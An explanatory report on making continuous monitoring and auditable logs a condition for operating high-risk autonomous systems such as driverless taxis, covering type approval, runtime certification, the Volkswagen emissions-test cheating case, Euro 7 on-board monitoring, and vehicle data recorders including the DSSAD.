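# Continuous monitoring and auditable records as conditions for operating high-risk autonomous systems

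## What does it mean to make monitoring a condition of operation?

A high-risk autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi or delivery drone, acts without step-by-step human direction in settings where its errors can seriously harm people or their rights. Regulators have usually decided whether to allow such a system based on evidence its maker gathered beforehand. Making monitoring a condition of operation adds an ongoing test. The operator collects data on how the system behaves in use, gives an authority access to it, and may continue operating the system only while the data keep arriving and stay within agreed limits.

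A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis drives 50 million miles a year, or about 137,000 miles a day. Under the older arrangement, an authority examines the taxi's design, runs or witnesses tests, and approves the type. Every taxi built to that design may then drive, and the approval lasts until the authority withdraws it or the maker materially changes the product.

The same fleet could instead have a permit with two extra terms. The first requires the operator to send the authority a weekly file of miles driven, collisions and software versions, and the permit lapses if the file does not arrive. Under the second, the permit lapses if collisions that injure someone rise above a stated rate per million miles. The authority can then stop the taxis without first showing that they have become dangerous, because the operator must show that they are still safe enough.

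The evidence also differs in both amount and kind. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it may apply to deploy light vehicles commercially. The taxi fleet would cover 50,000 miles in about nine hours.

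### The terms

Telemetry is data about a system's operation that the system sends or stores automatically. For a driverless taxi, this might be its position, speed, software version and the state of its sensors. A log is a time-ordered record of events, such as hard braking at 14:02 and a remote operator's response eleven seconds later. A record is auditable if someone other than the operator can check what happened and whether anything is missing. A regulator that receives a monthly count of collisions from a company cannot audit that count without the underlying logs.

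Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a system meets stated requirements. In type approval, a public authority makes that decision for a whole type of vehicle. The EU uses type approval, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, which is called self-certification. California's *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00* summarises the federal rule that nobody may sell a vehicle for use on public roads unless its manufacturer certifies that it meets the federal safety standards or holds an exemption from them.

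Type approval and self-certification can both serve as one-time certification, meaning approval based on evidence from before deployment. In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023) call such certification "static" because it reflects the vehicle's state at a single moment, typically production, and depends on a finite set of tests fixed in advance. They started with 27 documents on automated driving from international standards bodies, excluded those that were unavailable or irrelevant, and examined how the rest treat software updates to vehicles that are already certified. Only seven provided for such updates without a repeat of the authority's whole procedure. Continuous conformity assessment repeats the assessment on the deployed system, largely automatically, and the result can change the system's conformity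 status. The European standards body ETSI has written a method for it.

Any approval also has a scope. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which its makers designed it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The taxis' safety case might include the argument that they rarely strike pedestrians at night, because their sensors detected pedestrians in time to stop during tests. This argument relies on the assumption that the streets are lit about as well as those in the tests.

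Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs. If the city turns off half its street lamps, the taxis' inputs drift even though nobody has changed the taxis, and the assumption behind that part of the argument no longer holds.

### Supplement, condition or replacement

Proposals for "continuous monitoring" can mean different things in law. Suppose that injuries per million miles double in an autonomous taxi fleet after a software update. If monitoring only supplements a certificate, the operator reports the rise and the authority may investigate, but the certificate remains valid in the meantime. If monitoring is a condition for keeping the certificate, the rise, or a failure to report it, is itself a ground for shrinking or stopping the fleet. If monitoring replaces the certificate, the fleet has no earlier approval to rely on and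 may drive only while its latest assessment is satisfactory.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, treats monitoring mainly as a supplement to the conformity assessment. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities and ship updates throughout a support period, and since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first deadline of 24 hours. But *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reads the Act as requiring that assessment only once, when the product goes on the market, unless the product is substantially modified.

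New UN rules for automated driving give monitoring more weight but keep approval. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems that cover the driving system's whole life and, as UN News (2026) reports, must continuously monitor and report its performance after deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the drafting group's co-chair told the March 2026 session of the UN's vehicle-rules forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The legal instrument is still an approval regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026 under a title that includes the phrase "the approval of motor vehicles". It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

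Aviation has an older example. Airlines may fly twin-engine airliners on routes far from a suitable airport only with a special approval, known as ETOPS. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Appendix P to Part 121*, an airline must first be able to show that it can achieve and maintain the required engine reliability for its combination of aircraft and engine. After approval, it must keep monitoring that reliability, measured as the rate at which engines shut down in flight, averaged over the past 12 months.

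A training paper from ARSA (2024), the US trade association for aircraft repair stations, reproduces the ceilings on engine shutdown rates for the world fleet. For approvals of up to 180 minutes, the ceiling is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 engine-hours. For approvals of up to 120 minutes, it starts at 0.05 and drops to 0.02 once all operators have made the corrections their approval requires.

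The 2008 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an airline whose engines exceed their permitted rate to review its operations comprehensively, but exceeding the limit does not ground the airline. People must look for a cause, and they then decide what to do about it.

California's permits for driverless vehicles also make continuing evidence a condition, but they leave more to the regulator's discretion and set no numerical threshold. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer needs a safety case and test miles to get a permit. The permit has no end date and remains valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. The grounds for suspension include misleading data and an unanswered request for information, but not a collision rate. Short of suspension, the department can reduce the fleet, the area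 or the hours of operation, or require a test driver in the vehicle. It lifts a restriction once the manufacturer submits data that convince it the problem is gone. The imagined taxi permit is stricter than either the California rules or the aviation ones because it lapses by itself.

Replacement is much rarer, and the closest proposal to it comes from cybersecurity. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a security certificate can become outdated even if the product does not change. The Cyber Resilience Act requires that a product have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market, but an AI agent may find a hidden flaw the following week for roughly $100 an attempt. A new assessment would also cover only one moment in time, so he proposes that AI agents check and maintain conformity continuously. He has a commercial interest in this proposal because he works for Alias Robotics, which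 develops such agents, but his point about the limits of one-time assessments does not depend on that interest. The point applies only partly to an autonomous taxi's ability to see pedestrians, because it concerns attackers who keep improving.

### What would move from design time to operation

The idea of shifting part of certification into operation goes back at least to Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, defined certification as a judgement about one system in one setting: that the risk of harm from putting it to use there is low enough to accept. Such a judgement needs claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Aviation software standards of the time prescribed the evidence in detail and left the claims and the argument largely implicit. A safety case (Rushby prefers the broader term "assurance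 case") spells them out, and parts of it can then take the form of a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Engineers can prove that a system S satisfies a requirement R under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. Once those assumptions are written down, a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system's behaviour against a rule while the system runs, can test some of them in service.

Rushby's example of a broken assumption comes from a Boeing 777 flight near Perth in August 2005. The restart procedure in the unit that supplied the aircraft's motion data assumed that at most one accelerometer would be faulty. Two were faulty, and the autopilot responded to what were in effect random inputs. Rushby concedes that no monitor could have checked this assumption directly, since software cannot always identify which component has failed. He therefore adds monitors that look for behaviour unlike anything recorded during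 testing, and others that check safety properties of the whole aircraft.

A case from February 2005 shows why monitoring at the level of the whole aircraft matters. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A computer was issuing correct commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. A monitor that checked the computer against its detailed requirements would have found nothing wrong, because the requirements were at fault. Rushby suggests checking a simpler rule, that the pumps should activate at least once per hour.

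Monitors can also do damage when they act on what they detect. In 1997 the display system of an American Airlines A300 treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second as implausible and reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from it.

In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby proposed moving checks of assumptions and system-level safety properties into operation, an approach he called "just-in-time" certification. The assurance argument and most of the evidence would still come before deployment, and he said explicitly that runtime methods should not replace that work. He wanted monitoring for conditions engineers had not anticipated, because he thought existing assurance methods already made accidents rare in the conditions they had.

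Under dynamic certification, a proposal Kusnirakova and Buhnova credit to Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), regulators would approve pairs of uses and contexts and keep revising the list. A system would go through laboratory tests, then closely supervised real-world trials, then monitored deployment within the approved pairs, and it could move back a stage whenever the data warranted it. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this process to that for new medicines, which reach wider groups of patients as evidence builds up.

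They give the example of a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link, and so might come down on a delivery robot. Before trials, the designers might assume that the drone is as likely to lose the link as to regain it. Under that assumption, their model shows at least about a 93% chance that the drone completes its mission safely. If trials then show that the two chances differ, the designers return to the model and might limit the drone to places where the chance of losing the link is no higher than 15%. That could allow flights in the suburbs but not in the city centre until the drone has a better radio. Under dynamic certification, the limits on operation can thus change after deployment. It also requires more modelling at the start than conventional certification does.

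The later paper *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) attaches monitors to individual claims in a safety case. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or if the calculated confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, someone has to review that claim again. After a software update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and produce new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones. Because the status of each claim is updated separately during operation, one failed assumption need not invalidate the whole case. The team has implemented only the design-time part, on an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store.

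Researchers have not settled how much a given piece of operating data should count for or against a claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that learn, envisages safety cases that evidence from deployment can strengthen, challenge or invalidate, but says researchers have yet to develop principled rules for using evidence in this way.

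*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) does include such rules, at least for when evidence goes out of date. A named authority would permit a system to operate for a limited period and on stated conditions. Each piece of evidence would carry an expiry date, the exact configuration it applies to, and a list of what it depends on, so that a change to the system cancels only the evidence it affects. In the taxi fleet, new pedestrian-detection software would cancel the evidence from night-driving tests but not the evidence about the remote-assistance line. This comes closer than the other proposals to a permit that expires automatically. Srivastava, an independent researcher, has demonstrated the method only on an invented customer-refund agent, and nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

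## Why might a certificate issued before deployment not be enough?

A certificate issued before deployment rests on a prediction that the system will behave in use about as it did in the tests. The prediction can go wrong in four ways. Dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in a test of practical length. The maker may change the software after approval, or the world around the system may change. The system may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

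Sometimes the tests cover the wrong thing. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that traditional US federal vehicle standards did not address automated driving, so a car could meet every one of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". Regulators can fix that by writing better standards, but the four problems above would remain.

### Failures too rare to measure

Suppose a vehicle has a small probability p of failing on any given mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for very small p is almost exactly e^(−np). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester must drive so far that a vehicle failing at rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

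e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to road deaths. In 2013, Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance a fleet would need to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover it. The example fleet of 1,000 taxis, at 50 million miles a year, would have to carry passengers for five and a half years.

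That estimate assumes no one dies. If one person does, the same formula, extended to allow one death, requires about 435 million miles, or nearly nine years for the taxis. Even taxis twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. The table converts Kalra and Paddock's mileages into the time the taxi fleet would need to drive them. The last two columns assume that the fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

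| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for the taxis | Miles to show a 20% lower rate | Time for the taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 5.5 years | 11 billion | over 220 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 4 weeks | 161 million | 3.2 years |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 12 days | 65 million | 1.3 years |

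Testing before deployment may cover too few miles to show that a vehicle crashes no more often than human drivers do. If a vehicle completed all 100,000 of California's required test miles without a crash, the tester could rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash rates above about one per 33,000 miles. That is roughly 16 times the crash rate reported by human drivers.

The argument covers only evidence from driving, and makers have other sources. Kalra and Paddock note that engineers can test a curtain airbag in a laboratory, because the part is fairly simple and they can recreate the conditions it will meet. For whole vehicles, they suggest simulation, scenario tests and mathematical modelling, though they expect some uncertainty to remain whatever the method.

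Monitoring means that somebody collects the evidence about deaths and has to act on it, although the evidence accumulates no faster than it would in an unmonitored fleet. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulation of this kind, in which pilot studies produce data, review boards examine the data on a schedule, and the safety requirements change accordingly.

### Software that changes after approval

The calculation above also assumes that the same system drives all the miles. If the taxi operator releases new software every two months, each version drives only about 8 million miles, which is enough to put a limit on its injury rate but far too few to do the same for its death rate. The operator could combine the miles from several versions, but that assumes the updates didn't affect safety, which is what is in question.

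Kusnirakova and Buhnova reviewed standards dating from 2016 to 2022 and found provisions for updates in seven of them. These seven typically call for the maker to document the change, test it thoroughly and monitor the vehicle on the road to confirm that it still works as intended. In the rest, it is unclear whether a certificate remains valid after even a modest update, such as one that lets the car recognise a new type of traffic sign. Later standards may do better. Most of the standards reviewed call for simulated tests of unforeseen situations, but they deal less well with change over time, cooperation between vehicles and ethics.

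Laws usually require a new assessment after a major change. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires one after a "substantial modification". With any such threshold, small changes can still add up. If each of ten updates raises a fleet's crash rate by 5%, the rate ends up 63% higher, although no single update looked important.

Regulators could lower the threshold, but a fix for a known danger might then have to wait for the paperwork. Monitoring can avoid this delay by letting the maker release small updates quickly while the authority tracks their cumulative effect. It is less useful for judging a single update, because a 5% rise in crashes is hard to detect in the data.

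### Surroundings that change

In an invented example of drift, the taxis miss 2% of pedestrians on lit streets and 10% on unlit ones during testing. When the authority approves them, a tenth of the pedestrians they meet at night are on unlit streets, so they miss 2.8% overall. The city then switches off street lamps until half of those pedestrians are on unlit streets, and the overall figure rises to 6%. Both test results are still correct, but the certificate is out of date because the mix of streets has changed.

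People can also change their behaviour in response to the taxis. If pedestrians learn that the taxis always give way, they may start stepping out in front of them. A person waiting at the kerb would look the same to the sensors as before but would be more likely to walk into the road, so the link between inputs and correct outputs would have drifted.

The standard for judging safety can also change. Kalra and Paddock report that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A vehicle that matched the average in 1994 and never changed would have been about 59% deadlier than the average by 2013. An approval based on being "as safe as a human driver" therefore needs to include the date of the comparison.

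A carefully defined operational design domain partly answers the objection. If the approval covers only lit streets, the taxis are not allowed on dark ones. But someone still has to find out which streets are dark, and that information comes from operating the taxis. How much drift matters also varies between systems. The invented figures show how a certificate can become misleading, but not how often this happens.

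### Products that behave differently under test

In the best-known example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

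The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The California air regulator's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, lists four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports about 590,000 US vehicles and penalties of $2.8 billion for the criminal case and $1.5 billion for the civil claims.

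More testing helps to find rare failures, though slowly, but it would not have helped here because the cars would have passed the same laboratory test every time. Regulators needed measurements that the software could not distinguish from ordinary driving.

The EU has since moved part of the measurement into ordinary driving. The European Commission listed insufficient control of real-world emissions among the problems to solve when it prepared its new emissions rules, Euro 7. ICCT (2024), an International Council on Clean Transportation overview, describes Euro 7 as a type-approval law that also defines how to verify compliance on board the vehicle and off it. The detailed rules for cars and vans are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025).

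Under these rules, a car calculates its nitrogen oxide emissions per kilometre after every trip, using sensors, a model or both. It also checks that its emissions controls are working and gives each pollutant a status of "normal", "intermediate" or "error". The manufacturer must aim to have the error status appear once emissions reach about 2.5 times the legal limit.

The driver then sees a warning, which becomes permanent after 1,400 km. If the fault remains after 2,400 km, the car starts to restrict the use of its engine. The maker chooses one of four methods. The car may limit the driver to 20 more starts or one more tank of fuel, block starting after refuelling, or lock the fuel filler. Hybrids may continue on electric power.

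This is close to the imagined taxi permit that lapses automatically, except that it applies to one car at a time. The requirement is also very new. *The End of Non-Functioning Emissions Systems*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, reports that it has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans a year later.

A company willing to cheat on a test might also cheat in its monitoring software. To guard against this, the rules ban manipulating the data. Inspectors can also drive ten cars from the same family and compare each car's nitrogen oxide reading with one from a laboratory or portable instrument. If the cars' readings are too low by an average of 30% of the legal limit or more, the family fails.

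The data also cover some driving that official tests leave out. Each car records what share of a trip took place in extreme conditions, such as below −7 °C or above 38 °C, when an on-road check would not count.

Under this system, a car can still emit twice the limit without triggering an error. Carmakers send anonymised data to the authorities once a year, by the end of June for the previous calendar year, so data from a January trip may not reach an authority for almost 18 months unless the authority asks for it sooner.

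A similar rule now exists at the UN level. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) committed the EU to vote for a proposed UN regulation on on-board monitoring. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it days later as Regulation No. 180, with 34 votes in favour, none against and Japan abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *On-Board Monitoring and Environmental Vehicle Passport* (2026). The regulation sets type-approval requirements for monitoring systems, so a car's monitor itself needs approval before the car can be sold.

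### The case for approval before deployment

The main advantage of prior approval is that it can stop a dangerous product before it reaches the public. Even tests too short to prove that a system is safe can show that it is very unsafe. A defect that causes a serious failure once every 10,000 miles would appear about ten times in 100,000 test miles, and the chance of missing it completely would be about 1 in 22,000. If the taxis went into service with the same defect, they would have about 14 such failures on the first day. Monitoring would detect the problem, but only after people had been exposed to it.

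Applying for approval also forces a maker to write down what the system does, where it may operate and why it should be safe there, while changes are still fairly easy to make. Monitoring depends on this work. For example, a limit on missed pedestrian detections at night makes sense only if somebody has already worked out how many misses the safety case allows.

A certificate issued before deployment also provides legal certainty. A maker that knows the requirements in advance can decide whether to build a factory, and a buyer can expect a car that is legal today to be legal next month. Under the UN agreement that the Council's decision refers to, countries also recognise one another's approvals. That would be harder if approvals depended on operating data, because each country would have to accept the others' data and thresholds. An operator could also lose its permission through bad luck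 alone.

Defenders of approval can fairly add that few certificates are as static as critics suggest. Under Euro 7, inspectors can check the monitoring systems of cars in use for up to 200,000 km or ten years, and market surveillance authorities can test them for as long as the cars are on the road. If a family of cars fails, the authority must require the maker to take corrective measures. Approval law can therefore cover updates, wear and cheating while keeping the initial certificate.

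These points are strong arguments against replacing approval with monitoring, but weaker arguments against adding a duty to monitor. The power to inspect is useful only when an authority uses it, and the Volkswagen cars span seven model years. Euro 7 doesn't set a minimum frequency for inspectors or market surveillance authorities to check the monitoring systems. Before approval, the maker only has to show the monitor working on a single trip in a fault-free car, and nobody has to verify its accuracy at that stage. If a permit depended on regular data, authorities would receive the evidence without first having to suspect a problem.

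## What does an autonomous system have to record?

Suppose one of the example taxis hits a cyclist on a wet evening. Investigators want to know what the sensors picked up, and whether the software recognised the cyclist, mistook the bicycle for something else or missed it altogether. They need both the command the software gave and what the vehicle then did, because the two can differ. In Rushby's A340 case, correct commands never reached the fuel pumps. Investigators also need to know the exact software version and whether the automated system, a person in the car or a remote operator was in charge.

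A regulator also wants to know how often the taxis pass cyclists on wet evenings without hitting them, because one collision in a thousand such encounters would be alarming, while one in ten million might not be. An operator that saves data only when something goes wrong cannot say how many encounters ended safely.

After an ordinary crash, investigators can ask the driver what happened. Without a human driver, the driving system may hold the only account of the collision, as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes. This voluntary practice sets a minimum list of data to record and a common format. The US National Transportation Safety Board reached a similar conclusion from its own crash investigations, and its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* calls for data recording requirements.

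### How a vehicle recorder works

A typical recorder continuously writes measurements into a small memory called a buffer. Once the buffer is full, each new measurement replaces the oldest, so the buffer holds only the last few seconds. When an event such as a sudden change in speed triggers the recorder, it protects those seconds, keeps recording for a short time and saves the whole window in permanent storage. Without a trigger, the data are overwritten within seconds.

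Many ordinary cars already carry a simple recorder, called an event data recorder. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle-rules forum, publishes the rules for it in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). The recorder must save an event if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag fires. The saved data include the car's speed over the preceding five seconds and the change in speed during the impact.

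This trigger suits collisions with other cars and with walls, but it can miss a collision with a person. Suppose a taxi weighing 1,800 kg hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h. If the two move on together, conservation of momentum gives the taxi's loss of speed:

50 × 80 / (1,800 + 80) ≈ 2.1 km/h

Hard braking would reduce the speed by roughly another 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds, for a total still below 8 km/h. The recorder might therefore save nothing about a fatal crash unless the collision also sets off a safety device, such as a bonnet that pops up to protect pedestrians. Amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs would clarify the triggers and add data on collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

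A more sensitive trigger also fills the storage with false alarms. A recorder that holds 100 events and saves 20 a day must start overwriting old ones after five days. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, argue that sudden deceleration is a poor sign of a crash in lorries and buses, and happens too often to trigger a record meant to last several months. The storage problem is real, although the associations have an interest in simple rules because their members would have to build the recorders.

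The sampling rate also matters, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between measurements taken twice a second, and 1.4 metres between measurements taken ten times a second. In March 2026 the UN group that drafts the recorder rules chose the higher rate for the next version, according to GlobalAutoRegs, because regulators wanted it to reconstruct accidents. Industry had objected to the work involved.

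Another choice is how long before a crash the recording should start. The UK's Department for Transport showed the group a case from a US crash investigation in which the car alerted its driver in three stages. The first alert lasted five seconds and the second eight, so the first had been over for eight seconds when the third began. A recording that started seven seconds before the crash would have missed the first alert, and investigators judging whether the driver had fair warning would have seen only part of the sequence.

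The saved data must then survive the crash. An impact can cut the power before the recorder finishes writing, and a fire can destroy the storage. In February 2026 the group agreed on wording for power and communication failures but left fire-resistant storage unresolved. GlobalAutoRegs lists survival in post-crash fires among the topics proposed for the group's next round of work in November. Sending a copy off the vehicle protects against losing the data in a fire, provided the connection lasts long enough.

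### What the DSSAD adds

An event data recorder stores physical data about a crash, whether a person or an automated system was driving. Regulation No. 160 leaves out the date, time, location, vehicle identification number and any information about the driver. These omissions protect privacy, but they make the recorder a poor tool for determining who was in control.

The UN's draft Regulation No. 185 on automated driving therefore requires a second function, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Doherty (2021), presenting the early work on the DSSAD, cites the UN's definition of it as a function that records enough about the system and its malfunctions to establish the cause of any crash, along with the status of the automated system and the driver.

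The DSSAD keeps two kinds of data. One is a list of time-stamped events, each a short entry with a code and a time. The other is time-series data, meaning repeated measurements over a short window, which it saves only when something sets off a trigger. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* and TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a guide from a British transport research company, between them give these time-stamped events:

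- activation and deactivation of the automated driving feature
- departure from the operational design domain
- fallback responses, in which the system hands over control or brings the vehicle to a safer state, and unexpected handovers
- detection of a collision
- severe failure of the driving system, the sensors or other vehicle systems.

The time-series data cover the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. The recorder group has also agreed on a definition of the "detected objects" to record, and in April 2026 it agreed to make visual images mandatory. A correction to the draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), sets the recording window for these images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

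The event list can settle who was responsible even when the images cannot. In TRL's example of a crash in Great Britain, if the DSSAD shows that the automated system was driving, the company authorised to answer for it is legally liable, rather than the person in the driving seat. Small clock errors can matter, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in one second. A clock that is one second out could show a handover happening after a collision when it actually happened before.

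In *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), OICA complained that the earlier DSSAD rules, which applied to automated lane-keeping, set no common way to retrieve the data, and that some countries wanted extra items such as location. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data may be stored on the vehicle or elsewhere, but people entitled to them must be able to retrieve them through an interface that follows a published standard. If the vehicle has manual controls, its display must also show when the feature was switched on and off.

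The recording requirements do not yet cover near misses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a trigger for recording them based on time to collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other, so a taxi 20 metres from a cyclist and closing at 10 metres a second has two seconds left. By March 2026, the recorder group had moved near misses to a second phase because members still had to clarify the concept and what it would contribute to safety.

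The Commission later tested time to collision, among other measures, on a US set of driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports a score of 0.832 for telling crashes from normal driving, which usually means that a randomly chosen crash looks riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. That is useful, but normal driving is so much more common that a trigger with this accuracy could still save mostly uneventful clips. In an automated vehicle, the trigger also does not fire if the software misses a cyclist, because it then has no distance to measure.

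### Choosing events by risk

The UN rules list the events to record for one kind of machine, but two draft standards for AI systems in general leave most of that choice to the maker. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it. Both are meant to help makers meet the logging duty in the EU's AI Act. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard had reached its final draft by 5 June 2026 and the European one was out for consultation. The European standards body CEN had scheduled publication of its version of ISO/IEC 24970 for June 2027.

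Under the 2025 draft, the maker uses its risk assessment to decide which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones it should log. For the taxi, the maker might decide that the system should detect every hard brake, treat those near pedestrians as relevant, and log only the relevant ones that came too late to keep a safe gap. Triggers can come from ordinary operation (a software error, an unusual input), from automated monitoring (an attack, drift, an input outside the intended domain), or from a human who intervenes. The logging rate can also vary. For example, the draft describes logging more often during a cyberattack.

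A log entry can record the time, the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data and a level of severity. The maker must also explain in the technical documentation why it chose to log these events, how accurate the time stamps are and what the system does when the log's memory is full. An assessor can then challenge a poor choice before anything goes wrong.

Risk-based logging works best for risks that someone has anticipated, but much of the case for monitoring rests on unexpected ones. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. In the street-lamp example, a maker that did not regard lighting as a risk would have no record of light levels. It could start logging them after the first accident but could not recover earlier levels.

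VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, reports that the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 distinguishes changes in internal factors, such as sensor values, performance or data, from changes in external ones, such as users or the environment. Both kinds of change can produce the same symptom. If driverless taxis start detecting pedestrians with less confidence at night, the cause may be dirty camera lenses or a darker city. The operator could tell which from a log that included lens checks and street lighting, but not from a log of detection confidence alone. The cause matters because the operator can clean the lenses but may have to keep the taxis off dark streets.

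### The ethical black box

Vehicle recorders rely heavily on collisions as triggers, but many robots can do harm without hitting anything. A care robot might fail to call for help when someone falls. That failure is an omission, so there would be no impact to trigger a recording.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal state. They called it "ethical" because investigators would use it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so who should be held accountable. In a draft open standard published in 2022, they and two colleagues applied the idea to social robots. Their recorder, which can be a device or software, stores sensor data,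 movements and control decisions for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

Unlike an event data recorder, the proposed recorder also logs the robot's decisions and does not depend on a crash. In the care robot's case, investigators could see whether the microphone picked up the fall, whether the software classified the sound as a fall, and whether it then decided not to call. However, the record is much larger and is often made in somebody's home. The robot also needs rules on how long to keep the data. If it keeps only the last hour, the record of a failure that nobody notices until the next morning is lost.

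### A data budget for one taxi

An operator could keep all the data instead of choosing which events to record, but the volume makes this hard. Euro NCAP's *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance*, from the European car-safety rating programme, specifies equipment for recording test drives: four cameras, preferably with a resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels and 20 to 30 frames a second, and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) with 128 beams and ten rotations a second. Driverless taxis usually carry more sensors, so an estimate of their data volume based on this equipment is on the low side.

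At 3 bytes per pixel, one camera frame takes 2.8 megabytes, so four cameras at 30 frames a second produce 332 megabytes a second. If each lidar beam makes 1,800 measurements per rotation, at 16 bytes each, the lidar adds 37 megabytes a second. The total of 369 megabytes a second comes to 13.3 terabytes over a ten-hour working day, which would take about 12 days to upload at 100 megabits a second.

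The table compares this with smaller records. Its figures are based on the assumptions that video compression shrinks the camera data a hundredfold, that the taxi saves twenty 14-second clips a day, and that its software tracks 50 objects at a time, describing each in 50 bytes ten times a second. An entry in the event list takes 100 bytes, and a daily total takes 8 bytes.

| What the taxi keeps | Data per day | What investigators cannot reconstruct |
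|---|---|---|
| All raw sensor data | 13.3 terabytes | What the software inferred, unless they can rerun the same version |
| All sensor data, with compressed video | 1.4 terabytes | The exact images the software received |
| 20 triggered clips, with compressed video | 11 gigabytes | Anything that set off no trigger or happened before the window opened |
| A continuous list of detected objects | 0.9 gigabytes | Anything the software failed to detect |
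| 1,000 time-stamped events | 0.1 megabytes | How the taxi and the people around it moved |
| 100 daily totals | 0.8 kilobytes | Any single event, and any comparison nobody planned for |

The software's inferences therefore take up far less storage than the sensor data. The object list for the whole day takes less than a tenth of the space of the 20 clips. But the list alone is least useful where the software made its worst mistakes, because a cyclist the software never detected does not appear in it. Investigators need the sensor data for such cases.

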